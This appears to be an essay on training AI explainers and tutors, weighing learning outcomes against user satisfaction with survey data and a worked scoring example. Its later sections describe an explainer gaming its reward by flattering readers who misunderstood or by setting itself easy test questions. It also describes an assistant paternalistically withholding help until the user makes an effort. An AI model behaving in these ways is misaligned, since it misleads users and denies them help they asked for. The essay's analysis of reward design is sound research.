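In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI feedback during practice. They studied 885 college students who were learning tutoring skills, such as how to respond when a pupil makes a mistake. Some could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on their written answers. One student wrote, "Aaron, I see you made a mistake in the first step", and the feedback was to suggest looking at the step together, without mentioning the mistake. Students could then try again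 up to three times and rate the feedback as helpful, not helpful or incorrect.

Students overwhelmingly rated the feedback as helpful. Those who received it scored 0.10 SD higher on the final tests, but they had chosen to ask for it and may have been more diligent. After adjusting for this, Thomas and colleagues found significant benefits of about 0.3 SD in two of the seven lessons. The feedback may also have helped in other lessons, where the groups were too small to tell. Because nearly everyone gave the same rating, the ratings can't show which feedback helped more. Students also didn't have to try again before rating, so some may have been judging advice they hadn't used yet.

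If a developer has people answer a question before rating an explanation, their answers are already evidence of whether the explanation worked. The rating can still add information. A pupil may get the question right but report that she already knew the answer, or that the explanation took far longer than necessary. A pupil who gets it wrong may be able to say which sentence she didn't follow.

### How often researchers measure learning

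Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim each could support about learners. The table shows how many studies reached each level or a higher one.

| Evidence | Studies | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A component or a single response works | 88 | 100 |
| Teaching is of good quality | 76 | 86.4 |
| Learners do better on a task or interact differently | 27 | 30.7 |
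| People learn | 10 | 11.4 |
| People transfer what they learned or retain it | 1 | 1.1 |

The researchers warn that these percentages are not failure rates. Someone who builds a simulated student or a better rubric may not be claiming that anyone learned anything. The levels also don't measure how well researchers carried out a study, and a careful study of teaching quality can be better than a poor study of learning. Of the 34 studies that reported some result for learners or their tasks, ten (29 percent) measured human learning.

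Of the 88 studies the survey lists, 15 trained or optimised a tutor's behaviour, and only one of those, the Taipei experiment, measured human learning. Its algorithm chose problems and did not write explanations, so none of the 88 studies trained an AI model to explain better and then showed that people learned more from it.

AI tutors can help people learn, and Adak and colleagues cite several controlled experiments in which they did. The same paper also cites a tutoring system that made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading. In another study it cites, which included a delayed test, immediate success and lasting learning did not always go together. So we don't yet know which of the signals that are easier to collect would lead to explanations that people learn more from.

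### No test, no lesson and no choice

Many explanations have no obvious test, such as telling a widow why her husband died or a voter why prices have risen. Developers can often still write "what if" questions, such as whether prices would have risen without a drought, but experts may disagree about the answers. Developers can at least use a rubric to check that the explanation is accurate and states what is unknown. Quizzing the widow would be cruel, and how she feels after hearing the explanation may be the best evidence of whether it was good.

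People may also want an answer rather than a lesson. Learning outcomes suit people who are trying to learn, but someone pairing a phone with a speaker doesn't want to answer questions about radio waves. A suitable outcome for her would be getting the speaker to work quickly. The same person may want a hint while revising for an exam and a direct answer at work. An explainer trained on only one outcome will treat her the same way in both cases unless it can find out what she wants.

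The more serious objection is that training on outcomes alone can be paternalistic, because it lets the developer decide what people should gain from an explanation and how hard they should work for it. In Taipei, students had to solve each problem before they could go on, and the website blocked copying and pasting. When one student told the tutor, "Please tell me the answer", it asked what he had tried. This is easy to defend in a certificate course, where the students had signed up to learn Python, but it would be much harder to defend in an assistant that refused to fix someone's program until they had made an effort.

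Rewarding an explainer only for test scores would also give it no incentive to save people time. Chung and colleagues found that the benefit of adapted problems was closely tied to students spending more time on the website, and Socratic tutoring took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding learning per minute, or by letting people choose between a quick answer and a lesson.

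Ignoring what people like can also reduce how much they learn. Adak and colleagues report that long-term access to Khanmigo, a widely used AI tutor, did not automatically lead to much tutoring. If people avoid an explainer because it is tedious, they learn nothing from it, however well it teaches those who stay. Satisfaction therefore matters in practice even to someone who values only understanding. Developers should measure results for everyone who could have used the explainer, including those who gave up on it.

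### Three objectives

Developers who can test understanding still have to decide whether satisfaction matters in itself or only as evidence of understanding. On the evidential view, they should train on outcomes alone and use satisfaction ratings only where they help predict those outcomes. On the constitutive view, they could add a term for satisfaction to the training objective, or reward *earned* satisfaction by counting it only when the person passes a test.

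In the made-up example below, ten people read each of two explanations of the seasons, rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1 and answer a question about Sydney. Six readers of each explanation answer correctly. Explanation A makes it obvious to the other four that they haven't understood, while explanation B reads so smoothly that they don't notice. An explanation earns one point for each correct answer and half a point for each full unit of satisfaction.

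| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who pass | 6 | 6 |
| Average satisfaction of those who pass | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average satisfaction of those who fail | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Score for outcomes alone** | **6.0** | **6.0** |
| **Score with all satisfaction** | **9.1** | **9.8** |
| **Score with satisfaction only after a pass** | **8.7** | **7.8** |

A and B tie on outcomes alone. Counting everyone's satisfaction puts B ahead, but only because four people were delighted with an explanation they had not understood. If satisfaction counts only among people who pass, A comes out ahead, and an explainer gains nothing by pleasing people who fail, for example by agreeing with a pupil that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun.

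The rule depends on the quality of the test. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about one of the four confused readers would pass by guessing. A's score would rise to 9.8 and B's to 9.3. The difference would shrink from 0.9 to 0.5 because B's lucky guesser is so satisfied. An explainer that could choose its own questions could make them easy enough for everyone to pass, and then concentrate on polish.

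The result also depends on the weight given to satisfaction. If a seventh reader of B passed, with the same satisfaction as the other six, B would beat A by 9.1 to 8.7. But if satisfaction then had full weight instead of half, A would win by 11.4 to 11.2, although it taught fewer people. A developer who never wants to trade understanding for satisfaction could use satisfaction only to break ties.

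Someone who holds the evidential view may also have a reason to prefer A despite the tie, because its four confused readers know they need to ask again. If the developer repeated the test a week later, A might well do better on outcomes alone.
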